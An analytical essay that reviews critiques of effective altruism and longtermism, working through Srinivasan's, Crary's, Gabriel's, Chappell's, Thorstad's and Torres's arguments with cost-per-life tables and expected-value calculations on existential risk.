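Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's book, explains his arithmetic before attacking it. MacAskill measures good roughly in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. On his scale a year with untreated AIDS counts as 0.5, a year with treated AIDS as 0.9, and a year of blindness as 0.4. Suppose drugs improve a 40-year-old AIDS patient's life for five years and then give her five more. Compare that with curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70:

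- AIDS drugs: (0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 QALYs
- Curing blindness: 0.6 × 50 = 30 QALYs

The numbers depend on whom researchers ask. Srinivasan mentions that dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis guess 0.39.

MacAskill also asks what would happen if a person did nothing. If a doctor turns down a post in a poor country, someone else will probably take it and save most of the same lives. At his estimate of $3,400 a life, a financier who donates $50,000 a year for 40 years could save around 580 people whom nobody else would have saved.

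Srinivasan objects that such calculations take the world as given. Effective altruists estimate what one more person or dollar would add if everyone else carried on as before. MacAskill valued an Oxford student's run for Parliament at £8 million, using the historical odds of success and the resources an MP controls. Srinivasan asks what value the same method would give to becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, which would require estimating how good and how likely an unrecognisably different world would be. She calls effective altruism, so far, "a conservative movement" that studies power only to align itself with it.

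She doesn't think effective altruists have to endorse capitalism, since they favour whatever does the most good and could in theory support a revolution. But she argues that their calculations help less as problems become more political, until they have to rely on ordinary judgement like everyone else. She also admits that halfway through reading the book she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity MacAskill recommends that gives cash to poor households. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* welcomed the review as some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time.

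### Crary's three critiques

Crary (2021), in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, separates the institutional critique from a philosophical one and then joins the two.

The institutional critique, which Crary credits largely to economists and political theorists, is that effective altruists tend to assess simple actions with early results and neglect coordinated efforts to change the structures that keep producing suffering. Critics call this measurability bias. Crary's example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities by effective altruist principles. Nine organisations received its two highest ratings for 2019, and at least eight of them focused on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two concentrated on structural change. The evaluator said it was more confident in its assessments of short-term welfare improvements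 than in those of long-term efforts to change the system.

The philosophical critique concerns the standpoint behind such ratings, which the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". Anyone who adopts it sets aside their own attachments and counts everybody's good alike. Following Bernard Williams, critics often complain that this would force people to give up the commitments that make their lives their own. Effective altruists tend to dismiss that complaint as self-indulgent. Crary thinks a more serious objection is that a detached observer cannot see what matters morally. She draws on Iris Murdoch, Philippa Foot and Elizabeth Anscombe, who were at Oxford during and after the Second World War. They made room for the idea that values are real features of situations which only people with the right sensitivities can recognise. For instance, a remark may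 really be cruel, though someone with no feeling for cruelty would miss it.

Crary concludes that talk of "the most good" is confused. Benevolence is one of a good person's aims, and giving people what they are owed is another. Suppose a woman owes her neighbour $100 and could relieve more suffering by giving the money to charity. An effective altruist might say that she should pay the debt even though doing so will make the world slightly worse. Crary would reply that if paying is right, the result is the morally best one, because there is no standpoint outside morality from which to rank it lower.

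Crary's composite critique combines these arguments. She argues that words like "exploitation" both describe and judge, so understanding a society requires the engaged judgement that effective altruists try to put aside. If she is right, better data won't fix measurability bias. Effective altruists concentrate on simple interventions because detached measurement looks plausible only for those. Political movements try to change the norms people live by, and Crary thinks it is a mistake to evaluate these movements by their causal effects alone.

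She grants that many effective altruists are sincere but calls the movement a case of "moral corruption". She argues that it grew by fitting in with the economic system that produces much of the suffering it tries to relieve.

### What activists report

*Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* singles out two chapters of the 2023 volume that Crary edited with Adams and Gruen. In them, the animal advocates Brenda Sanders and Simone de Lima describe campaigns that promote meat substitutes through supermarkets and fast-food chains. The products cost too much for many people in poor American communities of colour and in Brazil outside the cities, and the shops that sell them are often hard to get to, so the campaigns will probably not change what people there eat.

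Crary adds that vegan groups in Black and Brown neighbourhoods often work through churches, markets and fairs, where results are harder to count than leaflets. She says charity raters act as "king-makers", causing some groups to lose funding and pressing others to change their missions to suit the metrics. Activists often keep their objections quiet for fear of alienating funders, so it is hard to know how common these effects are. Sanders writes more bluntly that refusing to fund her work means "upholding white supremacist ideas about which communities are worthy of support".

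In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) quotes that line and observes that many of the volume's contributors complain of losing out on funding. His suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, but charities that score well on the current metrics also have an interest in defending them. A lost grant does not show that the funder was wrong unless the unfunded work would have achieved more. The point about meat substitutes is better evidence because it identifies a specific mistake. Sanders can explain why a rater who assumed that each new supermarket product changes diets equally everywhere would overestimate the campaign.

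The volume's reviewer, who gives to GiveWell's charities but has argued against longtermism, thinks effective altruists should seek out such knowledge. But they reject the stronger idea that belonging to a community reduces the need for other evidence of effectiveness, because social causes are hard to see even for the people they harm.

### The argument in premises

The institutional critique can be set out like this:

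1. Unjust institutions cause much of the suffering that effective altruists try to relieve.
2. Changing those institutions would do more good than relieving the suffering.
3. Effective altruists prefer work with measurable results, and so neglect institutional change.
4. Relieving suffering without changing the institutions helps to keep them going.
5. Therefore effective altruists do less good than they could, and may prolong the suffering they relieve.

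The claim about causes is strongest for factory farming, where companies breed and confine the animals for profit. A parasite causes malaria, but poverty greatly affects who dies of it. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), the political philosopher Gabriel cites estimates that trade protectionism costs people in the poorest countries about $100 billion a year, and illicit financial flows another $25 billion. He finds many objections to effective altruism cogent but thinks the movement deserves support.

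Even when unjust institutions cause a problem, it doesn't follow that a donor should try to change them. Brian Berkey, who teaches business ethics at Wharton, argues that such efforts often have little chance of success. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he compares the donor to a battlefield doctor, who should still treat a wounded soldier instead of just protesting against the war. The comparison suits somebody who can treat patients but has no real prospect of ending the war. It is less helpful to a foundation that could pay for both doctors and protesters and has to decide how many of each.

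### Nets or a campaign

Suppose that bed nets save one life for every $5,000, so that $1 million saves 200. The same million could go to a campaign, perhaps for fairer trade rules, that would save 50,000 lives if it succeeded. The campaign does as much good as the nets if the money raises its chance of success by

200 ÷ 50,000 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.

The donation's value depends on how much it raises the campaign's chance of success. If it raises that chance from 10% to 10.2%, it saves an expected 100 lives, fewer than the nets would. Campaigns can also backfire. If the donation brings a 1% risk of a backlash that causes 10,000 deaths, the expected loss is 100 lives, and the donation must then raise the chance of success by 0.6 percentage points to match the nets.

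The assumed $5,000 is close to current estimates. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives average costs for the grants it directed in 2022–2024, and the other columns are calculated from those averages.

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives per $1 million | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | $5,500 | 182 | 0.36% |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 222 | 0.44% |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | 250 | 0.50% |
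| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 286 | 0.57% |

The threshold changes by less than a factor of two across the table. Two informed people could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about the campaign's chances, so more exact figures for nets would do little to settle the dispute.

Chappell argues that if critics' total evidence suggests that the campaign is the better bet, effective altruists should support it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for preferring it. He counts any relevant evidence, including the record of past movements such as civil rights, and doesn't require a randomized trial. He also criticizes Crary, Adams and Gruen for claiming that nobody can quantify the harms of structural injustice. Effective altruists make rough estimates of the harm of human extinction, he says, so critics need to explain why the harms of racism should be harder to estimate.

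His dilemma is a problem for anyone who says both that the odds are unknowable and that the campaign is clearly better, but it doesn't establish what the odds are. People remember the movements that won, and judging by those alone would make the next campaign look too promising. Without a list of comparable failures, a donor can hardly tell a 0.2% chance from a 2% chance. The reviewer of the 2023 volume thinks that, on present evidence, both reformers and revolutionaries can hold their views rationally. The reviewer suggests learning more from small-scale experiments such as communes, though these still depend on the society around them.

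Gabriel raises a practical difficulty for donors who redirect their money as the odds change. Abolitionists and civil rights activists persisted when their prospects worsened, which helped them gain expertise, win supporters and spot opportunities. Suppose a lost vote cuts the good that $1 million given to the campaign can do from 0.5 points to 0.3. A donor who recalculates will switch to nets, and if all the donors switch, the campaign will collapse. A careful donor can include the value of persistence in the calculation, but donors who openly reconsider every year will struggle to convince anyone that they will stay.

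Effective altruists usually assume that the first money spent on a problem achieves the most. *Effective altruism and systemic change* (Broi, 2019) directs the institutional critique at this assumption rather than at the movement's core principles. A campaign may need $10 million before it can reach enough voters to matter. If ten donors with $1 million each consider only what their own gift would achieve alone, none of them will give. Chappell answers that large effective altruist funders would pay for the whole campaign if they saw compelling evidence for it, and that smaller donors would organise to join in. Some of these funders have enough money, but it is less clear whether they look for such evidence.

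### Whether effective altruists ignore what they cannot measure

When Gabriel wrote, nearly all the top charities of GiveWell and Giving What We Can treated neglected tropical diseases, a field with plenty of randomised trials. These trials compare people or villages that receive a programme with similar ones that do not, so they work for projects that researchers can repeat in hundreds of villages but not for a national campaign. Gabriel worried that effective altruists, by demanding this kind of proof, had overlooked campaigning and damaged the reputation of groups that could never provide such proof.

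Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) replied in *Effective altruism: an elucidation and a defence* that Gabriel had described something much narrower than the actual movement, which isn't just utilitarianism applied to poverty programmes backed by trials. Gabriel himself mentions that the Open Philanthropy Project judged campaigning for prison reform in the United States to be cost-effective. The same funder has paid for campaigns to loosen limits on house building in expensive American cities. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommends groups that lobby for clean-energy policy.

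GiveWell has also become more willing to accept uncertainty. It directed about $427 million in the year to January 2026, and only 29% of that went to the four programmes in the table. The rest funded work such as malnutrition treatment, iron supplements and water quality, and some grants promoted policy change. In 2026 GiveWell began recommending its All Grants Fund to donors in general, whereas it had previously steered those who wanted the most certainty towards its Top Charities Fund.

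These examples refute the claim that effective altruists never support institutional change, but they don't fully answer Crary's objection. Most of GiveWell's newer grants still deliver health services, and people can relax building rules or subsidise clean energy without asking why a few people have so much money to give away. Critics who want more government-funded clinics and critics who want an end to capitalism often both call for "systemic change". Effective altruists have a good answer to the first group but have mostly not tried to answer the second.

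Effective altruists have found ways to save many people, whatever their measurements miss. GiveWell (2019) estimates in a running tally, last updated in October 2026, that the money it directed from 2009 through 2025 will avert more than 430,000 deaths. As a rough check, an older GiveWell estimate attributes about 340,000 lives saved to $1.45 billion given to the current top charities through 2024, or about $4,300 per life, which is consistent with the table.

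These are GiveWell's own model estimates, not counts of people known to have survived because of a grant. GiveWell (2025) calls its models "only very rough approximations" and is not satisfied with how it weighs different benefits against each other. Even if the true figure were half the estimate, it would exceed 200,000.

Gabriel questions how much of this an ordinary donor can take credit for. If she stopped giving, a large foundation might replace her donation, so her giving may mainly free the foundation's money for something else. His point is more relevant now that Coefficient Giving has raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it describes as a one-off surge. But preventable child deaths still far outnumber those that donors have paid to prevent, so small donations can add to large ones until foundations have fully funded the best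 opportunities.

Based on the cost of saving a life, Chappell warns that a critic who talks a donor out of giving $50,000 a year to these charities will cause about ten deaths a year, unless the money does as much good elsewhere. Critics can still be right about capitalism, but they take on a serious responsibility if they discourage people from giving before there is anything better to support.

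### Whether relief props up the system

The argument so far has been that effective altruists may miss opportunities. The claim that relief keeps unjust institutions going is more serious, because if it is true, some of their good work is harmful.

Crary makes this claim cautiously. She accepts that better conditions on factory farms can lessen the animals' pain, and even that welfare reforms might hasten the industry's end, but she thinks the reforms might instead make the industry more acceptable and help it survive. She offers no way to tell which is more likely. In the introduction to the 2023 volume, she and her co-editors argue more directly that effective altruists undermine their own aim by supporting some of the structures that cause suffering. Chappell calls this terrible reasoning, because democracy causes some suffering too, and people may still do the most good by supporting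 it if the alternatives are worse.

Gabriel describes how outsiders who provide public services can weaken the state's ability to provide them, which hurts the poorest most. Researchers could look for this effect. Suppose $1 million of donated nets would save 200 lives, but the government responds by cutting $300,000 from an equally effective malaria programme of its own. The donation would then save only 140 extra lives and would leave the ministry weaker the next year. Effective altruists should count that harm, and their principles allow them to. Gabriel also thinks that the language of charity may teach rich people to see themselves as benefactors and forget that they gain from unfair rules. This would be much harder to measure, so if critics are right about it, cost-effectiveness estimates will tend to leave it out.

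### Whether justice can be counted in lives

A critic who thinks lives saved are the wrong measure would still object if donors knew the odds perfectly. Gabriel gives several examples in which the programme that most increases welfare seems unfair. In one, a donor can help literate men in cities, who escape poverty fairly easily, or illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who need help more but benefit less from each dollar. If donors always help the men, they neglect the worst-off people.

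In another example, condoms prevent more deaths from HIV per dollar than drugs for people who already have it, so spending the whole budget on condoms saves the most lives. But most governments and affected populations have refused to leave the sick untreated. Gabriel suggests that people may value living in a society where they can hope for treatment if they fall ill, a benefit that estimates of lives saved don't count.

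Oxfam's chief executive said that educating children only where it is cheap would abandon those in South Sudan. Chappell thinks this is backwards, because if the same money could teach 100 children there or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan would abandon 900 more children. His reply is convincing if only the number of children matters. It will not convince people who think that the worst-off have a stronger claim, or that Oxfam owes something to communities it has already promised to help.

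Some proposals would keep effective altruism's calculation but change what goes into it. Gabriel suggests that effective altruists use equality and the needs of the worst-off to break ties, check their recommendations for violations of rights, and give extra weight to the worst-off for donors who want it. If a donor counts a rural widow's gain as worth twice a literate man's, the programme for widows ranks higher if it achieves more than half as much as the programme for literate men. In *Effective Justice*, Crisp and Pummer (2020) consider a parallel movement that would try to promote justice as effectively as possible.

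Crary would say that they repeat the error, since someone still has to decide, from no particular standpoint, how much justice is worth one life. GiveWell's experience gives her some support. GiveWell considers only three main outcomes, says that its way of weighing them lacks a clear rationale, and reports that its staff members value them very differently. They can't use data about malaria to determine how many years of higher income equal a child's life.

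But her argument is compatible with more of GiveWell's work than she suggests. She accepts that acting well often means promoting other people's welfare, and that it makes sense to call some outcomes better than others when pursuing that aim. A person who has decided to prevent children's deaths can therefore compare bed nets with vitamin A supplements without adopting the point of view of the universe. Her critique is most damaging where effective altruists rank such work against paying a debt, repairing an injustice or defending a right.

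The reviewer of the 2023 volume offers another reason to doubt that impartial giving requires detachment. In 1999 an interviewer asked Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments inspired much of the movement, why he paid for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease. Singer said it was probably not the best use of his money. Adams thinks Singer failed to understand that he was right to be moved by his duty to someone who had cared for him. The reviewer finds Singer's unease understandable, because care at £800 a week comes to about £200,000 over five years, enough by effective altruists' estimates to prevent 50 children's deaths. In the reviewer's experience, effective altruists feel no less for their families than other people do, but they feel more for strangers and need a way to decide whom to help when they cannot help everyone.

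Srinivasan would object that the sum leaves out what matters most. People should console a bereaved friend because she is their friend, not because they have already done enough good elsewhere. This is true, and it explains why many people would think less of Singer if he had refused. But it doesn't settle how a wealthy person should use the money left after caring for friends and family. The reviewer adds that when rich people know mostly other rich people, caring only for those close to them also perpetuates inequality.

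Crary's claim that political action needs another standard than its effects is harder to sustain. People who campaign against factory farms want fewer animals to suffer, and to choose between lawsuits, boycotts and talking to churchgoers, they need some idea of which will work. Crary recommends replacing effective altruism with efforts based on an understanding of capitalism because, she says, only these have a chance of being "more than accidentally effective". That is a claim about results, and effective altruists can reasonably ask for the evidence. Her claim that it takes involvement to recognise a result is more convincing. A rater counting vegan meals might never notice that a campaign had changed how people think about animals.

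### When every objection becomes better effective altruism

Effective altruists have a general reply to the institutional critique, which is that their own principles already commit them to supporting anything they have overlooked that does more good. Berkey argues that no version of the critique is both plausible and at odds with the movement's core commitments. Others describe the critique as "internal", meaning that effective altruists could answer it by applying their principles more faithfully.

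Critics find this reply too easy. If effective altruists could support nets, a revolution or Sanders's outreach and be equally faithful to their principles, those principles seem to have very little content. Srinivasan argued in 2015 that if effective altruists must do the most good possible, they have to overhaul their lives in ways that most people cannot imagine, which MacAskill doesn't ask of them. If they need only try to make things better, she argued, every decent person already agrees with them. Chappell partly concedes the point when he writes that he would call the core principles truisms if people didn't neglect them so widely.

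A neglected truism can still be worth repeating, and this one has consequences that many people reject. MacAskill applies cause neutrality even to people he has met. After visiting women with childbirth injuries at a hospital in Addis Ababa, he decided against donating to the charity that supports the hospital, because he thought that seeing their suffering gave him no reason to favour them over people he could help more. Srinivasan thinks that even a brief meeting can create a moral tie, and because this is a definite disagreement, MacAskill's principles cannot be empty.

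The reply has less force as a defence of the movement. Chappell sets aside what effective altruists do as a question for sociologists and defends the idea that some version of the project is worthwhile, whereas Crary mainly attacks organisations that move hundreds of millions of dollars. In her foreword to the 2023 volume, Srinivasan similarly says that political critics should look at which structures a movement tends to reinforce, not only at what it says about itself. A funder that ignored good evidence for institutional change year after year would be at fault even if its stated principles were perfect. The internal reply is therefore credible only if criticism sometimes changes where the money goes. GiveWell's move beyond its top charities is a modest sign that funders do change course, though its own research and growth may explain the move just as well as outside criticism.

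Crary has a further reason for refusing to count as an internal critic. Effective altruist groups have tried to become more diverse, but she thinks they cannot make room for feminists or anti-colonial thinkers who reject detached evaluation altogether, because accepting what these thinkers say would mean giving up the groups' guiding principles. She is right that changing the metrics would not resolve this disagreement. She and an effective altruist could support the same farm campaign and still disagree about why it was worth supporting.

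### The awkward case of AI safety

The charge that effective altruists fund only what they can measure fits AI safety poorly. When Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016, he had no trial evidence and doubted whether the problem was tractable. Much of the field's policy work also targets institutions, including the laws that govern AI companies. Chappell cites spending on existential risk as proof that effective altruists will make speculative bets when the expected benefit is large enough.

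The earlier example shows how speculative these bets are. To match $1 million of nets, AI safety research would have to save an expected 200 of the eight billion people now alive, which means lowering the chance of everyone's death by one in 40 million. The trade campaign needed an improvement of 0.4 points. No one can observe a change of either size, but the smaller one is much further from anything a campaigner has experienced. Funders who accept guesses about AI therefore cannot dismiss the campaign merely because its prospects are hard to estimate.

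In a 2015 review, Srinivasan complains that effective altruists have no estimate of the value of a revolution, and that they multiply tiny probabilities by vast future populations to justify work on AI. The two complaints are compatible if effective altruists make guesses selectively, and her harshest remark is that people can get exactly the answer they want from the model. She was not surprised that technology investors liked a theory on which their own industry's work had overwhelming humanitarian importance. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, has since extended her criticism to the movement's concern with the far future.

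The reviewer of the 2023 volume compares longtermists to revolutionaries without alleging bad motives. Both pursue a small chance of an enormous improvement, and both could make things much worse. Someone has to imagine possible futures before anyone can assign them probabilities, and effective altruists have taken theirs largely from a few prominent people and from science fiction. The reviewer recommends also consulting liberation movements, artists and novelists.

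Effective altruists can defend the difference in treatment by arguing that fewer people work on AI risk than on left-wing politics, so an extra dollar does more good there. They can also argue that nearly everyone agrees extinction would be bad, while people disagree about whether the end of capitalism would be good. Chappell makes the second argument when he admits that he wouldn't know where to begin with someone who thinks abolishing capitalism is the best bet for improving the world. He sets the question aside as a political and empirical disagreement. Crary considers it the main question because she thinks factory farming and much human poverty will continue for as long as capitalism does.

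## The weight given to future people

Longtermists who rank AI safety above bed nets often appeal to the number of people who could live if humanity survives. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom assumed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about 100 years, that makes ten million billion future lives:

1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

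He then considered lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

A reduction in existential risk far too small to detect would therefore do as much good as saving a hundred million people. Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because he left out space settlements and minds running on computers, which would make the number of future lives vastly larger.

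Set out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who live in the future matter as much as people alive now.
2. If humanity gets through the present dangers, it will probably last long enough for vastly more people to live than are alive today.
3. The world is better for containing these people, provided that their lives are good.
4. People today can lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, if only slightly.
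5. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.
6. Therefore lowering that chance usually does more good than helping people alive today.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill defends weak longtermism, which counts improving the far future among today's main moral priorities. He and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves have also defended strong longtermism, which makes it the overriding priority. Crary points out that MacAskill offers the public the weak version and champions the strong one in scholarly work. A weak longtermist can want more money for reducing existential risk and still pay for bed nets first. Bostrom's arithmetic, taken at face value, supports the strong version, because hardly anything done for people alive today could match a hundred million lives.

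### The need for lasting safety

Bostrom counts all 10¹⁶ lives as lost if humanity dies out soon, which in effect makes the demanding assumption that it would otherwise have lasted the full billion years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives an example in which the chance of extinction is only 0.001% in every thousand years. Humanity would then have about a 0.005% chance of surviving for a billion years.

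The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023). He grants, for the sake of argument, that additional happy people make the world better and that one should maximise expected value. In his simplest model, every century has the same extinction risk r, and every century of human life has the same value v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

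Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk, so that it falls from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, because the survivors keep this century and have a chance at the later ones. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

or f centuries of human life. The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. If the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism makes it worth less. Taking one point off a 20% risk gains a twentieth of a century, while taking one point off a 2% risk gains half a century.

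In Bostrom's example, the change reduces the gain from 100 million lives to 50. Lowering a 20% risk by 10⁻⁸ removes one part in 20 million of it, which amounts to 50 lives with a billion people per century.

Thorstad also tries assumptions that favour longtermists. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 4.5 times the present century. If instead people could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century at once, the gain would be worth only five-ninths of the present century. Those who believe that the present risk is high can get much larger numbers only if they also believe that the danger will soon pass. Following the astronomer Carl Sagan, longtermists call the dangerous period the "time of perils".

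The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period and then falls. The first row applies Thorstad's formula to a perilous period of one century, and the other rows give his own results.

| Length of perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
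| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the risk falls to 0.01% right after this century, removing a fraction f of the present risk is worth about 2,000f centuries. If the danger lasts one more century, this value falls to 1,600f centuries. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

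Longtermists therefore need a reason to expect that humanity will soon become safe and stay safe for a very long time. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and gain virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad answers that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting the world would make each of their governments responsible for at most twenty times as many people, and so give it at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, which is far too little. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas longtermists mostly fear new technologies. Technology meant for safety can also add to the danger, since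 a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most to AI safety researchers, that advanced AI will end the time of perils. Bostrom has suggested that a single power might use advanced AI to control every other risk. If so, the time of perils could be short, and building the AI well would be enormously valuable. But people who rely on this argument have to believe that AI is dangerous enough to kill everyone and yet, if built well, dependable enough to protect humanity for millions of years. Many critics would also regard a world under a single power as a catastrophe.

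A longtermist can reply that reducing existential risk may be very valuable even if lasting safety is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall to one in ten million per century as soon as this century ends. That possibility alone makes removing a fraction f of the present risk worth about 20,000f centuries. The math is sound, but nearly all the value now comes from a scenario to which the longtermist gives only a 1% chance, and nobody has good grounds for choosing 1% over 0.001%. Thorstad's objection weakens the claim that existential risk must outweigh everything else, but it doesn't show that reducing the risk is a poor use of money, and Thorstad says that doing so may still be valuable.

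### People now alive

Extinction would also kill the eight billion people alive today. Even counting only their lives, $1 million spent on AI safety does as much good as $1 million spent on bed nets if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in 40 million. It is hard to know whether the money would lower the risk that much, but the comparison doesn't depend on the value of unborn people or on forecasts spanning a billion years.

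Longtermists make this argument too. Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021) mentions that some people defend work on existential risk purely for the sake of current generations. Chappell cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who think that reducing global catastrophic risks is probably cost-effective on those terms. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* adds that a civilisation that survives still has the chance to solve its other problems.

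A person can reject even weak longtermism and still make AI safety a priority if the danger could arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today. But longtermists and people who count only the living can favour different policies. Suppose that delaying a powerful AI by ten years would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, saving an expected eight million living people, but that the AI would have prevented a million deaths a year through better medicine. The delay would save eight million lives and lose ten million, so somebody who counts only living people should oppose it, while a longtermist who adds even a modest number of future lives should support it. Advocates of AI safety therefore can't defend every policy they favour by its benefits to people now alive.

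### Lives as containers of value

Most of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives belong to people who would never exist if humanity went extinct, and it is not obvious that this would make anyone worse off. In the 2021 Aeon essay *Against longtermism*, Torres argues that longtermism treats people as containers of value. Torres is criticizing total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being. On that theory, a death and a missing birth are equally bad if they remove the same amount of happiness and have the same side effects.

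Torres later illustrated the problem with two imaginary people. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people 1,000 years from now. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born 1,000 years from now. If both remove the same amount of well-being, total utilitarians must judge their acts equally bad, although almost everyone would consider Joey a murderer and Suzy at worst a nuisance.

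Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) answers an earlier short book in which Torres made similar criticisms. Belfield concedes that many of them apply to Bostrom, but says that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill have restated longtermism so that it doesn't need total utilitarianism. Ord, for example, also appeals to virtue and to what people owe earlier generations, who left them a world to look after. Balwit, then a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, says that neither she nor Bostrom is a utilitarian.

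In a line-by-line rejoinder to Balwit, Torres said that Bostrom's private beliefs were irrelevant. Torres argued that the published arguments depend mostly on the total view, whatever their writers believe, and that a qualification makes no difference if it changes no conclusion. Torres was willing to care about the long term, for instance by sparing people in 5,000 years from nuclear waste, but objected to the further idea that people today must bring as many happy lives as possible into existence.

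Chappell takes the middle position that people have strong reasons to care about those who exist or will exist anyway, and weaker reasons to bring more good lives into the world. On this view, Joey's act is much worse than Suzy's. This removes the most repellent implication but leaves the priorities almost unchanged. If each merely possible life counts a thousandth as much as an existing one, Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk is still worth 100,000 lives. Chappell is content with that result because he wants to show that preventing extinction is important on many moral views. It will not reassure Torres, who fears that the huge number of possible future people will outweigh the needs of the living.

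The alternative view, which philosophers call neutrality, is that additional happy lives are neither good nor bad. Chappell finds it abhorrent because it makes a future utopia no better than a lifeless rock and implies that a good enough party for people alive now could compensate for the end of humanity. He adds that even people who hold this view agree that additional miserable lives are bad, so they should still worry about futures full of suffering, which would make them longtermists of a kind.

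Balwit tries to show what neutrality misses by imagining that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. Many people would grieve for the children they had wanted. She thinks there would be a further loss, because nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres denies this and asks whether anyone mourns Jack, a man whose parents never conceived him.

Both examples are persuasive, and they are easier to reconcile than Balwit and Torres suggest. People can want humanity to continue without regretting each person who might have been born. Someone with that attitude would see extinction as a tragedy beyond the deaths it involves, but wouldn't have to believe that ten trillion future lives are ten times as good as one trillion, which Bostrom's multiplication also requires.

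Crary refuses to choose between these positions. She thinks that longtermists and their opponents in population ethics, the field that studies how to value different possible populations, both assume that an observer outside all human relationships can add up well-being. She rejects that standpoint, as she does when effective altruists take it towards living people, and says that longtermists' "moral math" "simply falls apart." She therefore thinks philosophers should dissolve the question about additional happy lives instead of answering it.

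If she is right, her objection is more fundamental than Torres's, because no adjustment to the weights would answer it. But Crary also wants people to fight for a just and livable future. A government deciding how much today's taxpayers should pay to protect people in 2200 has to compare the two groups' interests somehow, even if it reasons about what one generation owes another rather than total well-being. Her argument gives good reason to distrust a figure like 10¹⁶, but less guidance on what to use instead.

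### What a vast future could justify

Torres's most serious charge is that longtermism can license atrocities. In an example from Häggström that Torres quotes, the CIA tells the US president that somebody in Germany is building a weapon to wipe out humanity and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The agency doesn't know who or where the person is. A president who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic may conclude that a nuclear attack should kill everyone in Germany:

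- Expected future lives saved: 10¹⁶ × 1/1,000,000 = 10 billion
- People killed: about 84 million

The answer depends entirely on counting possible future people. Counting only people now alive reverses it, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

Belfield answers that this is an old objection to every form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, and that longtermists needn't be consequentialists. Balwit says that longtermists have written at length about the danger of letting tiny probabilities of huge gains dictate decisions, and that Bostrom was among the first to warn against it. Longtermist organisations publish arguments against doing harm for the sake of a good cause. Ord and MacAskill co-wrote a book on moral uncertainty that recommends giving weight to several ethical theories. Balwit also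 says that Häggström, who supports longtermism, resents how Torres used his example.

Of these replies, moral uncertainty is a weak safeguard if people apply it by multiplying each theory's values by the probability that the theory is true. A president who gives total utilitarianism a 10% chance of being true still counts an expected billion lives in favor of the attack. A firm prohibition on killing innocent people is a much stronger safeguard, because it rules out the attack before anyone calculates. *Effective Altruism* (2020), by MacAskill and Pummer, already contains such a constraint. The president should also doubt the estimate of one in a million, and consider whether a nuclear attack might set off a war that threatens humanity more than the original weapon did.

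Torres replied that the good character of present-day longtermists did not answer the criticism, which was about an idea that had already reached some of the most powerful people in the world. Torres warned that a believer who takes the numbers seriously but ignores the caveats could do terrible things. Crary similarly finds "frighteningly few safeguards" even among longtermists who oppose violence. Both are warning about what could happen, and neither names an atrocity that anyone has committed for longtermist reasons.

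The warning applies fully to strong longtermists who maximise expected value without constraints. Those who accept that people have rights that no amount of expected value can override avoid it, but they have given up part of the reasoning that made the argument seem powerful.

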